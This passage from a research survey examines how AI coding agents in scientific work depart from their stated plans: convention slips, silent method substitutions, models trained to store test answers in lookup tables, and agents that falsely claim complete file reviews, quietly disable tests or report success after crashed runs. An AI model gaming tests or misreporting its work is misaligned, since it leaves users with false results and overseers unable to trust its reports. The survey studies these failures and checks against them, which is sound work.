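*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 57 tasks that involve reconstructing an image from indirect measurements, such as the signals from an MRI scanner. In one part of the benchmark, the models received a correct plan and had ten rounds to get each function to pass its tests. The largest category of failure (42.1%) was "numerical-convention drift", meaning internally consistent code that uses a different sign, scale, axis order or normalisation from the reference. In another 28.2% of failures, the agent ran out of rounds before producing usable code. Convention errors therefore made up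 about three-fifths of the failures in code that the agents finished.

One of the MRI tasks shows how such an error looks. The scanner records the same slice of the body with several receiver coils, each more sensitive to some regions than to others. Leaving aside complex numbers, the program should combine the coils' images like this:

combined image = Σ (sensitivity × coil image) / √(Σ sensitivity²)

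All seven models left out the division. The resulting image has the right dimensions and looks plausible, but it is too dark where the coils are weak and too bright where they are strong. The image passed the structural tests, and only a number-by-number comparison with the reference exposed the error.

Chen and colleagues then ran Claude Opus 4.6 on this task 50 times, and it made the same mistake in 47 runs. They conclude that the model has the necessary knowledge but rarely uses it. The repetition rules out a random typing error. The three successes are weaker evidence that the model knew the formula, because models in this part of the benchmark can revise their code after a failed test, so it might have found the missing factor by trial and error.

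These runs don't establish that the code departed from the model's reasoning, because the plan came from the benchmark and the paper doesn't report that reasoning. If the model wrote that it would divide by the combined sensitivity and then left the division out of the code, it made an implementation slip. If its reasoning never included the division, the code may have followed that incomplete reasoning exactly.

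Conventions also cause trouble in large, established programs. In *ScienceIDE*, mismatches with the codebase's conventions accounted for 71.4% of Fable 5.1's failures and 64.9% of Astra's, with each task given equal weight. LAPS, a plasma simulation program, has a rule for when to keep the previous time step instead of adopting a new one. In one task, both models rebuilt the routine without that rule. Their code ran and matched the reference at low resolution but diverged at high resolution. In all four attempts at a task from the ocean model MITgcm, the two models truncated the same coefficient in a table, which made one chemical tracer wrong and left another correct.

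Habit is a less obvious explanation here than in the MRI task, because a model can easily overlook a rule that exists in only one program, whatever it has learned from other programs. *ScienceIDE* doesn't report whether the agents' reasoning mentioned these conventions, so its percentages also describe a coding weakness. The percentages are rough because a reviewer assisted by a model assigned the causes while knowing which attempts had failed, nobody repeated the review independently, and 17 of the 125 failures remained unexplained.

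### Sound plans with faulty analysis code

Slips are easier to identify when the agent writes a plan first and somebody compares the code with it. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way, using public data on 7,802 patients treated for macular degeneration, an eye disease. An earlier study had analysed the data, and the researchers had its results and code for comparison but withheld them from the agent.

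The agent received one of three levels of instruction. At the first level, it only had to propose research questions. At the second, it received definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own statistical analysis plan and carried it out. At the third, it received a plan written by the investigators. The researchers tried each level three times in each of three versions of Claude (Chat, Code and Cowork), for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen runs involved an analysis, and 17 of those produced results.

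One outcome was the time until a patient could read at least 70 letters on an eye chart. The agent had to fit a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change the rate at which patients reach such a milestone. In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for initial vision was 1.434, meaning that every five extra letters at the start raised that rate by about 43%. The main errors in this part of the analysis were:

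| Error | Where it occurred | What the plan said | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of injections included in the model | One Cowork run | The agent's own plan excluded it | Nothing; the hazard ratio was 1.329 |
| Vision entered as categories | One Chat run | The agent's own plan specified a continuous scale in steps of five letters | The script crashed |
| 184 cases missing | Seven of the nine runs with the agent's own plan | It apparently left the exact boundary open | Nothing; the sample was 5,794 instead of 5,978 |
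| Number of injections included in the model | All eight completed runs with the investigators' plan | The investigators' plan excluded it and explained why | Nothing; the hazard ratio ranged from 1.219 to 1.436 |
| Follow-up periods split into too many intervals | One Cowork run with the investigators' plan | It described how to structure the intervals | Nothing; the model appeared to predict better than it did |

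In the first two errors, the agent departed from its own reasoning. In the Cowork run, it wrote the most detailed of the nine plans. It said that the number of injections must stay out of the model, but then included that number. The estimated effect of initial vision fell from 43% to 33%, and the program gave no warning. In the Chat run, the crash forced the agent to correct its code. The summary described only the corrected run.

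The researchers judged these two runs to have the best plans. The run with the vaguest plan had the right number of cases and a hazard ratio of 1.427, close to the reference. The nine runs show that an agent can write code that violates its own precise plan, but they are too few to show that the detail of a plan makes no difference.

The cases were missing because the code selected patients with a strict inequality, the kind of error made by writing "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". The plans apparently didn't specify whether to include patients exactly at the boundary, so this was an undocumented choice. It was also hard to detect from the results, because the median time to reach 70 letters stayed between 2.03 and 2.04 years in all the completed runs, with or without the missing cases.

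Of the eight completed runs under the investigators' plan, seven had the right number of cases, but all eight included the number of injections in the model. This seemed to affect the hazard ratio in only half of them. Four runs had hazard ratios between 1.219 and 1.264, and the other four had ratios between 1.430 and 1.436. A checker who compared only the hazard ratios would have accepted four models that broke the plan. The agent disobeyed an instruction in these runs, but the paper doesn't report what the agent said it would do, so we can't tell whether it also departed from its own reasoning. The paper is also inconsistent about the injections. According to its text, the plan excluded them from the model, but a note to the results table describes them as a required variable that the agents failed to treat as changing over time.

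The error with the intervals is the most misleading, because it made the analysis look better. The agent switched from the statistical language R to Python and divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, the share of patient pairs it ranks in the right order, from 0.749 to 0.867. In the same run, the results showed that patients with better initial vision lost their good vision sooner, the reverse of the reference result. The agent called this paradoxical but still reported it.

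An analysis can agree with the reference and still be unsound. When the researchers tested the original model, several of its variables violated the assumption that their effects stay constant over time.

### A good strategy without a valid trajectory

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between planning and coding in spacecraft design. The study used a problem from the 12th Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition, in which teams plan a fleet of ships to mine asteroids chosen from 60,000 candidates. Each model wrote 100 initial plans, and a model judge scored them on 26 criteria set by experts who had worked on the problem. The average score rose from 9.3 for GPT-4 Turbo to 21.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no attempt produced a solution that passed the competition's validator.

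Del Campo and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro debug 20 of its own drafts, with up to 20 attempts at each. They identified inconsistent units and coordinate systems as the most serious recurring problem. A Lambert solver calculates the orbit that connects two positions in a given time. If, for example, the solver takes distances in kilometres but the agent supplies them in astronomical units, the Earth's distance from the Sun becomes 1 km instead of about 150 million km. When such a mistake made the solver fail, the agent often wrongly concluded that it needed to search a wider range of launch dates. It rarely printed the intermediate values that would have exposed the mistake, and its repairs often broke something else.

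The paper goes too far in concluding that the models' limitation lies "entirely in the implementation". Gemini 2.5 Pro's plans averaged 17.19 out of 26, missing about a third of the criteria, and were especially weak at coordinating several ships. The score also depends on which model judges the plans. On a small sample of them, GPT-5 gave an average of 14 and Gemini 3 Pro gave 19.

del Campo and colleagues didn't compare each failed program with what its own plan said. Some of the unit errors may be slips, but a plan that says only "use a Lambert solver" makes no commitment about units. The study therefore shows that models could describe much of a good strategy before they could program it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the complete lack of valid solutions probably doesn't carry over to current ones.

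### Assigning one cause to each failure

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted slips more directly in *DiscoverPhysics* by checking whether faulty code matched the agent's verbal account of the physics. Their agents investigate simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion. After up to 16 rounds of experiments, the agent submits an explanation of the law and a Python function that predicts how particles will move.

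Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made 55 attempts on the 11 public worlds. Predictions were too inaccurate in 30 of Opus's runs and 20 of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.7 then analysed all 50 failures in two passes. It first read the full record of a run and wrote a short summary, with up to six specific mistakes. Working mainly from that summary, it then assigned the failure to one stage of the work:

| Stage of the failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
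|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 3 | 5 |
| Missed the relevant signal in the data | 1 | 0 |
| Saw the signal but drew the wrong inference | 10 | 5 |
| Had the right idea but wrote the wrong code | 8 | 8 |
| Met a contradiction and didn't act on it | 8 | 2 |

For each failure, it also chose the one missing ability that would most likely have changed the outcome. It chose "write code that faithfully implements the verbal reasoning" for five of Opus's failures and none of GPT-5.5's.

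In one set of labels, GPT-5.5 had eight failures from wrong code, but in the other it had none from code that contradicted its explanation. A likely reason is that it often had trouble with close encounters between particles, which were the main problem in eight of its runs. In one world, four of its programs used the right force law but failed when a particle passed straight through the source, where the force becomes infinite. One of these programs sent the particle far out of the area. If the agent had stated only the force law, its code matched its reasoning, and the failure came from a numerical detail that the reasoning left open.

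Two of Opus's runs in a different world are clearer departures. In one, the agent described the physics correctly, but its code measured distance from the origin of the coordinates, which is right only when the source is at the origin. In the other, the agent had the right form of the force law but set its overall strength with a formula involving α, the law's only adjustable parameter. When the benchmark's software fitted the law to the data, it moved α from 0.5 to 0.275 to compensate for the wrong strength.

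The second run also shows that assigning each failure a single cause undercounts some causes. The paper uses this run, or one with the same fault, to illustrate another category as well, failing to act on signals from the fitting software. Both categories are reasonable, since the agent wrote the wrong code and then overlooked a sign that something was wrong, but the run can count towards only one. GPT-5.5's zero therefore means that unfaithful code was never judged its main problem, though it may still have written some.

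Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that one failure can have several causes. They also note that Opus 4.7 was analysing its own runs, and they published its output so that others can check the labels. They examined only failed runs, so the analysis misses any program that departed from its explanation but still predicted the motion accurately.

It would be more informative to record every fault in a run, then correct them one at a time and rerun the program after each correction. In the example with α, freeing the overall strength would show whether the coding error alone caused the failure.

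### Three possible mechanisms

The first possible cause is habit. Models learn to write code from existing programs, so they may write a formula in its common form even when their reasoning calls for a less common one. Chen and colleagues call this "probabilistic mode collapse". The results on the MRI task fit this explanation, as does the poor performance of models in unfamiliar programming languages. But the 50 repeated runs show only that the error is systematic, not that the training data caused it, because a model that had never learned the right formula would also keep making the same mistake. A better test of this conjecture would state the unusual convention explicitly and compare how often models violate it with how often they violate a common one.

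Habit might also explain why the agent kept adding the number of injections to its model. The eye study suggests that language models reproduce patterns they can see more reliably than they follow plans to leave something out. A plan to omit a variable has no corresponding line of code to copy. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by comparing instructions to include a variable with instructions to exclude one.

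The second possible cause is that the reasoning is too coarse. "Take the inverse-variance weighted mean" specifies the method but not whether `polyfit` squares its weights. The agent has to work that out while writing the code, and nothing in its reasoning will reveal a mistake. In a similar failure in *Imaging-101*, a model explicitly set the radius of the region in a CT scan to what it believed was the library's default. The real default was different, so the program reconstructed the image with slightly wrong geometry.

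The eye study comes closest to testing this mechanism. Only two of the nine runs that used the agent's own plan selected the right number of cases, compared with seven of the eight that used the investigators' more explicit plan. This suggests that spelling out a detail can prevent an error. However, the two plans differed in many ways, and repeated runs in the same version of Claude were often nearly identical, so this isn't a clean experiment. Coarse reasoning can't explain the Cowork run, in which the agent stated the exclusion precisely and still violated it.

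A third possible cause is that the agent loses track of its commitments during a long session. Some harnesses delete earlier text when the prompt gets too long. Chen and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi K2.5 spent three very long turns trying to match one calibration value. Its estimate moved away from the target of 49.18, from 48.24 to 34.27. Its output repeatedly overflowed the space available, the harness cut the history, and the model decided to wait for a user, though none was present. This shows that a model can lose track of its task, but the run produced unfinished code rather than code that departed from a plan.

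Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that repeating a plan during a run helped, which gives this mechanism some experimental support, but their plan was a list of general phases for repairing software rather than a formula. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent is more likely to depart from a formula it committed to 100 steps ago than from one it committed to five steps ago, so this explanation of slips in scientific code is still largely conjecture.

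### Diagnosing a slip

Once a checker suspects a slip, three steps can help to confirm it and find its source.

The checker should repeat the run by keeping the stated plan fixed and having the agent write the code again in a new session, so that any differences arise in the coding. If the fault appears in only some runs, the agent can carry out the plan but doesn't do so reliably. Such instability is common. Among the models that *ScienceIDE* tested at least three times on every task, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three valid attempts. Astra's outcome varied on eight of 85 tasks and Gemini's on 33.

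Agreement between runs is much less informative. If a model makes the MRI error in 94% of its runs, the chance that three independent runs all contain it is 0.94³, or about 83%. A majority vote can even favour the mistake. In the eye study, seven of the nine runs with the agent's own plan gave the wrong number of cases, so a vote would have rejected the two correct runs.

**Restating the commitment next to the code** would, in the eye study, put "exclude the number of injections" beside a model formula that contains it. Starting the check from the commitments is especially useful for catching omissions, because a reader who starts from the code might see nothing odd about an extra variable.

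In the system that Chen and colleagues built for complete imaging tasks, when a program fails, a model judge must compare its formulas with the plan before attributing the failure to the plan. The judge's instructions list typical mismatches, such as a flipped sign, a missing normalisation factor or an optimiser that isn't in the plan. The paper doesn't compare results with and without this step, so the step's effect is unknown.

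**Ask for the formula before the function.** The agent should write out what the code will calculate, including the units and the exact meaning of each input to a library function. For `polyfit` with a constant m, measurements yᵢ and weights wᵢ, the function minimises

Σ (wᵢ(yᵢ − m))²

while an inverse-variance weighted mean minimises

Σ (yᵢ − m)² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard error. The two expressions are the same if wᵢ = 1/σᵢ, not 1/σᵢ² as in the script.

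If the code already exists, the checker should ask for the formula in a session that contains the commitment but not the code. Otherwise the agent may simply describe what the code does. The answer helps to locate the fault:

| Formula the agent gives | What the code does | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Something else | Implementation slip, or a deliberate substitution |
| Wrong | The same wrong thing | Mistaken reasoning or missing knowledge |
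| Correct in some sessions, wrong in others | Varies | Unreliable knowledge of the formula |
| Too vague to check | Anything | The commitment needs more detail |

This is only a guide, because the agent may know the formula in the new session without having thought of it in the original one. The original trace, if available, is better evidence of what the agent intended.

Few studies have measured how much these steps help. In the eye study, none of the original runs tested the assumptions of the Cox model. When the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostic tests, the agent performed them in 17 of 18 runs. Agents will therefore usually perform a check when asked, but the study didn't measure how many slips such checks would catch. del Campo and colleagues report that warning a model about its most common errors was extremely useful, but give no figures for the improvement.

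The best evidence for writing the formula first comes from the MOOSE experiment by Song, Liu and colleagues. Fewer simulations ran with the wrong physics once software compared each model's stated equations with its input file. The improvement may be smaller for ordinary Python code, where a person or another model has to make the comparison.

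## Causes: the agent swaps the stated method for an easier one

An agent often discovers that its stated method is impractical only when it runs the code. The program runs out of memory, a data set won't download, or a calculation planned for one hour is still going after ten. To get a result, the agent may find it easiest to change the method, the data or the scale of the experiment. If it makes that change without revising what it said it would do, it has made a method substitution.

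### Two ways to fix a memory error

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, describe a typical case. An agent has to train a neural network on images of 256 × 256 pixels, but the graphics processor runs out of memory. The agent changes the code to shrink every image to 64 × 64 pixels, and the program then runs. The smaller images have a sixteenth of the pixels and lose fine detail, so the network's accuracy is poor evidence of how well the stated method works.

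The agent could instead keep the images and process fewer at a time. Suppose the network learns from batches of 32 images. For each image, the program calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the network, and it then makes one adjustment using the average of all 32. It doesn't need to hold all 32 images in memory to find that average. With a technique called gradient accumulation, it can process 16 groups of two images and adjust the network only after the last group:

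average of 32 gradients = (average of group 1 + … + average of group 16) / 16

Two images of 256 × 256 pixels contain as many pixels as 32 images of 64 × 64, so this repair saves roughly as much memory as shrinking the images. It takes longer, but the adjustment is the same apart from rounding. The main exception is a network with a component such as batch normalisation, which rescales each image using statistics from the group it is processed in.

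Other obstacles also leave a choice between keeping the method and replacing it:

| Obstacle | Repair that keeps the method | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| The images don't fit in memory | Process fewer at a time and accumulate the gradients | Shrink the images |
| A pretrained model won't download | Get the same file from another source | Train a new model from scratch |
| The data set is unavailable | Stop and ask for access | Simulate the data |
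| 1,000 bootstrap samples take too long | Spread them over several processors | Draw 100 |

If an agent writes "I'll shrink the images because of the memory limit" before it shrinks them, it has revised its commitment, so the change is not a departure. The smaller images may still be useless for the scientific question.

### Thirty attempts to reproduce published work

The memory error is an illustration, not one that Yu and colleagues observed in a run. Their evidence comes from an agent that reproduced 30 well-known pieces of machine-learning research using ABE-Ralph, a framework they built to make agents keep to a published method.

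ABE-Ralph starts from a contract, a structured file that lists the paper's claims, data sets, comparisons and expected results, along with the available hardware and time. One contract covers DPR, a method for finding passages of text that answer a question. It specifies two collections of questions and requires a comparison with BM25, an older method based on keywords. The expected result is that DPR finds a suitable passage among its top 20 results for 78% of questions, and the attempt fails if BM25 does equally well or better. When the code crashes, the agent is allowed to change settings such as the number of images processed at once, but not anything the contract specifies.

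ABE-Ralph then applies three checks:

- **Numerical.** The new method must beat the older one if it did so in the original paper, and the result must be close to the published one. With a tolerance of 5%, a score of 0.75 would be close enough to 0.78.
- **Semantic.** The code's logic, the logs and the conclusions must fit the paper's claims.
- **Structural.** The code must contain the required components, connected in roughly the same way as in a reference program.

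According to Yu and colleagues, 93% of runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 were free of what they call "methodological hallucinations". The other 17 had 33 problems between them, in five categories:

| Category | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | An image-generation experiment completed four of 12 planned conditions |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | A pretrained summarisation model wouldn't download, so the agent trained one from scratch |
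| Method integrity collapse | 5 | A text generator failed, so the agent replaced it with a string lookup |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | With little data, a shallower image network did better than the full one |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | The results file used the label "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

The summarisation example shows how one substitution can reverse a conclusion. The original model, PEGASUS, was pretrained on a huge collection of text before being adapted to particular tasks. The agent instead trained its version from scratch on 50,000 examples. That version did worse than two older models that PEGASUS was supposed to beat.

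### How many of these runs involved a substitution?

The figure of 17 runs overstates the problem because it includes runs where the agent didn't swap its method for an easier one. A wrong label in a results file is a formatting error. A conclusion can reverse at a small scale even when the agent carries out its plan exactly. Stopping early isn't a substitution if the agent reports it.

The two categories closest to substitution are protocol degradation and method collapse, which together cover 11 runs, with no run in both. Some of these may not be substitutions. In one, the paper records a method collapse only because training became unstable and the expected improvement disappeared. In two others, the agent never ran the comparison that the paper's claim depended on. The clearest substitutions are two runs that trained a model from scratch instead of using a pretrained one, one that tested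 a language model on tasks other than the paper's, and one that left out the difficult training examples the method relied on.

Another of the 11 is a clear misreport. The agent had to test a learning method on simulated robots, but all nine of those runs crashed. Its report still claimed success at continuous control, based on a simple pole-balancing task that doesn't involve continuous control.

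ABE-Ralph compares code with a published paper, but a checker here needs to compare it with the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrote "the download failed, so I'll train from scratch", the code followed its latest stated plan, even though it broke the contract. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the agents wrote something like this. They categorize failures by searching the verification results for phrases such as "from scratch" and "substituted", which can't show that an agent made a change without saying so.

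Some of the examples are unreliable too. In the paper's detailed account of the text-generator run, the generator answered from memory when its search for relevant passages failed, and was then right 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the search worked. That account doesn't mention a string lookup. The paper also uses DPR as an example of wrong labels in one place and lists it as free of problems in another.

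The three checks are also weaker in the appendix's pseudocode than in the main text's description. The numerical check only looks for entries with the right names, and the final decision doesn't depend on whether that check passed. The semantic check gives Claude the paper's claims and the agent's report, but not the code. The structural check searches the main program for required components, but the example contract doesn't list any. If the software works as the pseudocode describes, an agent could hide a substitution by writing a misleading report.

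Yu and colleagues tried to measure the value of each check by removing one at a time. The full system averaged 44.2 out of 100. The score fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 5.5 without the semantic check and 1.6 without the structural check. They conclude that the semantic check matters most.

This conclusion is weakly supported. The experiment removed related instructions from the agent's prompts, such as to audit its work in depth, so it partly measured the effect of better prompting. The score combines design, reliability, rigour and completeness, so it could fall without any increase in substitutions. The results are also hard to reconcile with the headline result, in which ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 and Claude Code 51.0. The paper doesn't explain why the full system scored 14.6 points less in the experiment that removed instructions, a difference far larger than the effect of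 any check.

### Rewards for passing the tests

When an obstacle stops an agent from carrying out its plan, training is one likely reason the agent presents an easier method as the original one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the score depends on passing tests, training favours any code that passes, whatever method it uses.

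Jia, Benton and Easley demonstrated this swap in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026), using two small models from Google's Gemma family. Each model received a faulty program and the tests that its repair had to pass. The reward depended only on those visible tests, so the model could earn it by storing the expected answers. Suppose a program should multiply together the whole numbers from 1 to a given number, and the tests check that 3 gives 6 and 5 gives 120. A lookup table containing only those two answers would pass the tests but fail for 4.

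The models learned to store test answers in lookup tables, and did so increasingly often. Their pass rate on visible tests soon approached 100%, while their pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never included the table, so a reader might see a seemingly genuine analysis of the bug followed by code that only stored the answers.

Jia and colleagues then tried four changes to the training. Each kept the same reward but changed how the model learned from it, aiming to make the answer depend more on the written reasoning and less directly on the prompt.

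| Change | What happens when training updates the model | Lookup tables in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't draw directly on the prompt | Much more common |
| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the prompt, but training doesn't strengthen that link | Still almost never |
| CoT Gradient | Only the reasoning text directly shapes the update | Much more common, and most consistently so |
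| FACT | Training disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt | Much more common |

Three of the changes therefore exposed the shortcut, but none removed it. The models kept writing lookup tables and performed about the same on the hidden tests. In some cases, code that had departed from the stated method now openly followed a bad one. That helps a checker who reads the trace, but not someone who only uses the program. The measure of visibility was also generous, since it counted any reasoning that contained code for a lookup table, even if the model didn't admit that this was a shortcut.

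Larger models also memorise tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 programming tasks that ranged from a simple file reader to an operating-system kernel. Every frontier model did extremely well on the visible tests but failed hidden ones that imitated real use. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the test cases. An agent reproducing a scientific paper can do something similar when it knows the published number, and the audit with ReAgent found one project whose code simply contained the reported result.

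People can create the same incentive without training a model, by running an agent many times and keeping the best score. If breaking the rules raises the score, this procedure favours the runs that broke them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the highest scores in its comparison of coding agents came disproportionately from runs that had violated the rules, so it recommends auditing runs before ranking them.

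### What a trace can reveal about intent

When a checker finds that the agent shrank the images, it is natural to ask whether the agent knew that this broke its plan. The answer depends on what it wrote after the memory error. Here are three invented examples:

| Trace | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|
| "Out of memory. I'll resize the images to 64 pixels." | The agent knew about the change and announced it |
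| "Fixed the memory error." | The code departs from the plan, but the agent may have forgotten the plan, considered the change trivial or concealed it |
| "The plan requires 256 pixels, so I shouldn't resize. I'll do it anyway and leave it out of the report." | The agent knew that the change broke the plan and intended to hide it |

A trace that doesn't mention the change is therefore not evidence of deception. The agent may have mentioned it in reasoning that the visible summary left out. The lookup tables also show that training can teach a model to use a shortcut without teaching it to mention it. But the omission doesn't show that the agent was unaware of the change either.

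Real traces sometimes contain evidence that the agent knew it was doing something it shouldn't. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. The sessions were ordinary software projects, and the 2% figure does not measure how often agents deceive deliberately, because an agent can misrepresent its success without reasoning this way.

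Many false reports could be honest mistakes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the false claims (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". It may well have believed that it had succeeded, but it had uploaded the work to a different branch from the one the user's request depended on, so the task was unfinished.

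### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) studies a simpler kind of false claim that the agent could have checked against its own records. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks agents to review a collection of files and report how they scoped the review. The five scenarios include checking 240 mathematical proofs and deciding whether a payment service is ready for release. All the files fit within the amount of text that each model can process at once, so nothing prevents the agents from finishing.

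The researchers tested 12 models in 1,140 runs. They used the record of tool calls to determine which files each agent had read. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. A model judge then compared this list with the agent's report. The researchers also planted defects in the files to see whether the agents would find them.

| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
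|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Missed some files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Missed some files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Missed some files but claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80.4%) were misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it hadn't. The rate was above 50% for every model. The runs that admitted to incomplete reading missed the most defects, but their users knew not to rely on the review.

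In this report's terms, a false claim to have read every file is a misreport. The incomplete review would also be a departure if the agent had written in its plan that it would read them all, but the study didn't examine the agents' plans, and it wasn't about scientific code. Its scenarios were made demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably elicit the behaviour, so the 80.4% isn't an estimate for agents' work in general.

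Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent. The information that contradicted each claim was in the agent's context or in the records of the agents it had delegated work to, but the agent may not have used it. Some of their examples suggest an explanation other than deception. When models approved a proof with a faulty step, they often restated the step in its correct form, as if they had recognised a familiar proof without checking the one they were given. They also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A similar process could lead an agent to describe the standard version of a method instead of the code it wrote, although nobody seems to have tested this.

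### When the experiment fails to deliver

Agents doing research have another reason to exaggerate, because an experiment can run correctly and still produce a disappointing result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", tested agents on InnovationEval, an evaluation from the research group Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. They could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement from the human technique.

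A weak technique can look better if the agent runs it several times and reports only the best run. If the scores vary randomly around the same average, following a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, even though the technique hasn't improved. If the plan was to report the average of all ten, reporting only the best one departs from it. If the paper calls the best score typical, it misreports the result. The execution log would show the other nine runs, but not whether the agent meant to mislead anyone.

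Choosing among analyses can produce the same bias, but agents don't necessarily choose the one with the most impressive result. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examined agents that analysed employment data and had to decide, for example, whether to count all employees or only full-time ones. The researchers reran each agent's final analysis with the alternatives it hadn't chosen. The results suggested that the agents considered which choices were sensible, not only which were statistically significant. The paper cautions that its findings don't establish that Claude models resist choosing an analysis based on its results.

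### What might prevent substitutions

The most direct remedy is to specify in advance which repairs an agent may make. For the image experiment, the instructions could let the agent change how many images it processes at once but not their size. The results for ABE-Ralph are mildly encouraging. In a comparison where all systems received equivalent specifications, it scored 90 out of 100 for alignment with the original research, compared with 78 for Claude Code. But Yu and colleagues don't report how many substitutions Claude Code made, so we can't tell whether ABE-Ralph made fewer. The 11 runs with degraded protocols or collapsed methods also show that an agent can break its contract.

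The instructions should also make an honestly reported failure an acceptable result. Otherwise, an agent that can't run the stated method can complete its task only by replacing the method. A suitable instruction would be: "If the method doesn't fit in memory after the permitted repairs, stop, save the error message and report that the experiment was not completed. This counts as a valid result." The research protocol in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), for example, requires agents to keep negative results and failed runs, forbids them to drop failed runs from the average, and treats running out of budget separately from a crash.

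There is little evidence on how well such instructions work, and the closest evidence concerns training. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI addressed false claims by its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, and reported that this mitigated the problem. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so this doesn't prove that it failed. The training may also have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they left a tedious one unfinished.

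The effect of delegation is better measured. In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to other agents, with 600 runs in each condition. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. A larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading (93.8% instead of 80.7%), but because there were fewer of them, the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183. Delegation therefore helped mainly by getting more of the work done. It would probably help less with an experiment too large for the available memory.

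*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, a research system that protects its evaluation by preventing agents from changing the data or the scoring code. Arbor records failed experiments as evidence for later attempts and accepts an improvement only if it also appears on a separate test. On six research tasks, it achieved more than 2.5 times the average relative improvement of Codex and Claude Code. This shows that a system can keep a record of failures and still perform well, but the comparison didn't measure whether agents swapped the stated method for an easier one.

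Agents can also correct themselves if they have a chance to before publication. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment where research agents shared their work on a common server. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, although no rule required it. The count doesn't measure how many false claims went uncorrected.

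Researchers could test the instruction to report failure directly by giving agents experiments that can't run within the memory limit, telling half the agents that an honest failure is a valid result, and counting how often each group substitutes an easier method. They should also include experiments that only need a careful repair, because the instruction might encourage agents to give up on work they could have finished.

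## Checking the methods and numbers in papers that agents write

Most people who use an agent's research will see only the paper, so they depend on it to describe what the code really did.

### How a departure becomes a misreport

An agent that planned a weighted mean but coded a plain one could misreport the result simply by copying from its own records. Its plan already contains a well-written description of the method, and its output file contains the number 11.0. If it copies the description from the plan and the number from the file because that is easiest, it will call 11.0 the weighted mean. To avoid the mistake, the agent would have to remember the change or reread the code, and often nothing makes it do either. This is only a plausible explanation, but it fits Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's finding that reports drift back toward abandoned plans.

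A draft can also keep an old description after an agent has openly changed its plan. People make this mistake too. Baumgärtner and Gurevych list several causes of discrepancies between papers and code in human research, including code changes that never reached the manuscript, simplifications for readability, and papers written by someone other than the programmer. The last cause also applies to systems that assign planning, coding and writing to different agents.

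*PaperDoctor* (2026), a system that gives feedback on unfinished papers, found a clear misreport in a paper on catalysts from Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems. According to the methods section, the program used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn each material into a list of 768 numbers. The code never loads SciBERT, and all three relevant files name a different model, which produces lists of 384 numbers. A reviewer without the code would have had no reason to doubt the description. The paper and code don't show what the agent had planned, so the code may or may not also have departed from the agent's plan.

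### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

In the largest test of whether agents' papers match their work, Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, October 2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. For each problem, they received the original paper, its code and data, and a task description with the rules for an acceptable submission. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before it considered its work complete.

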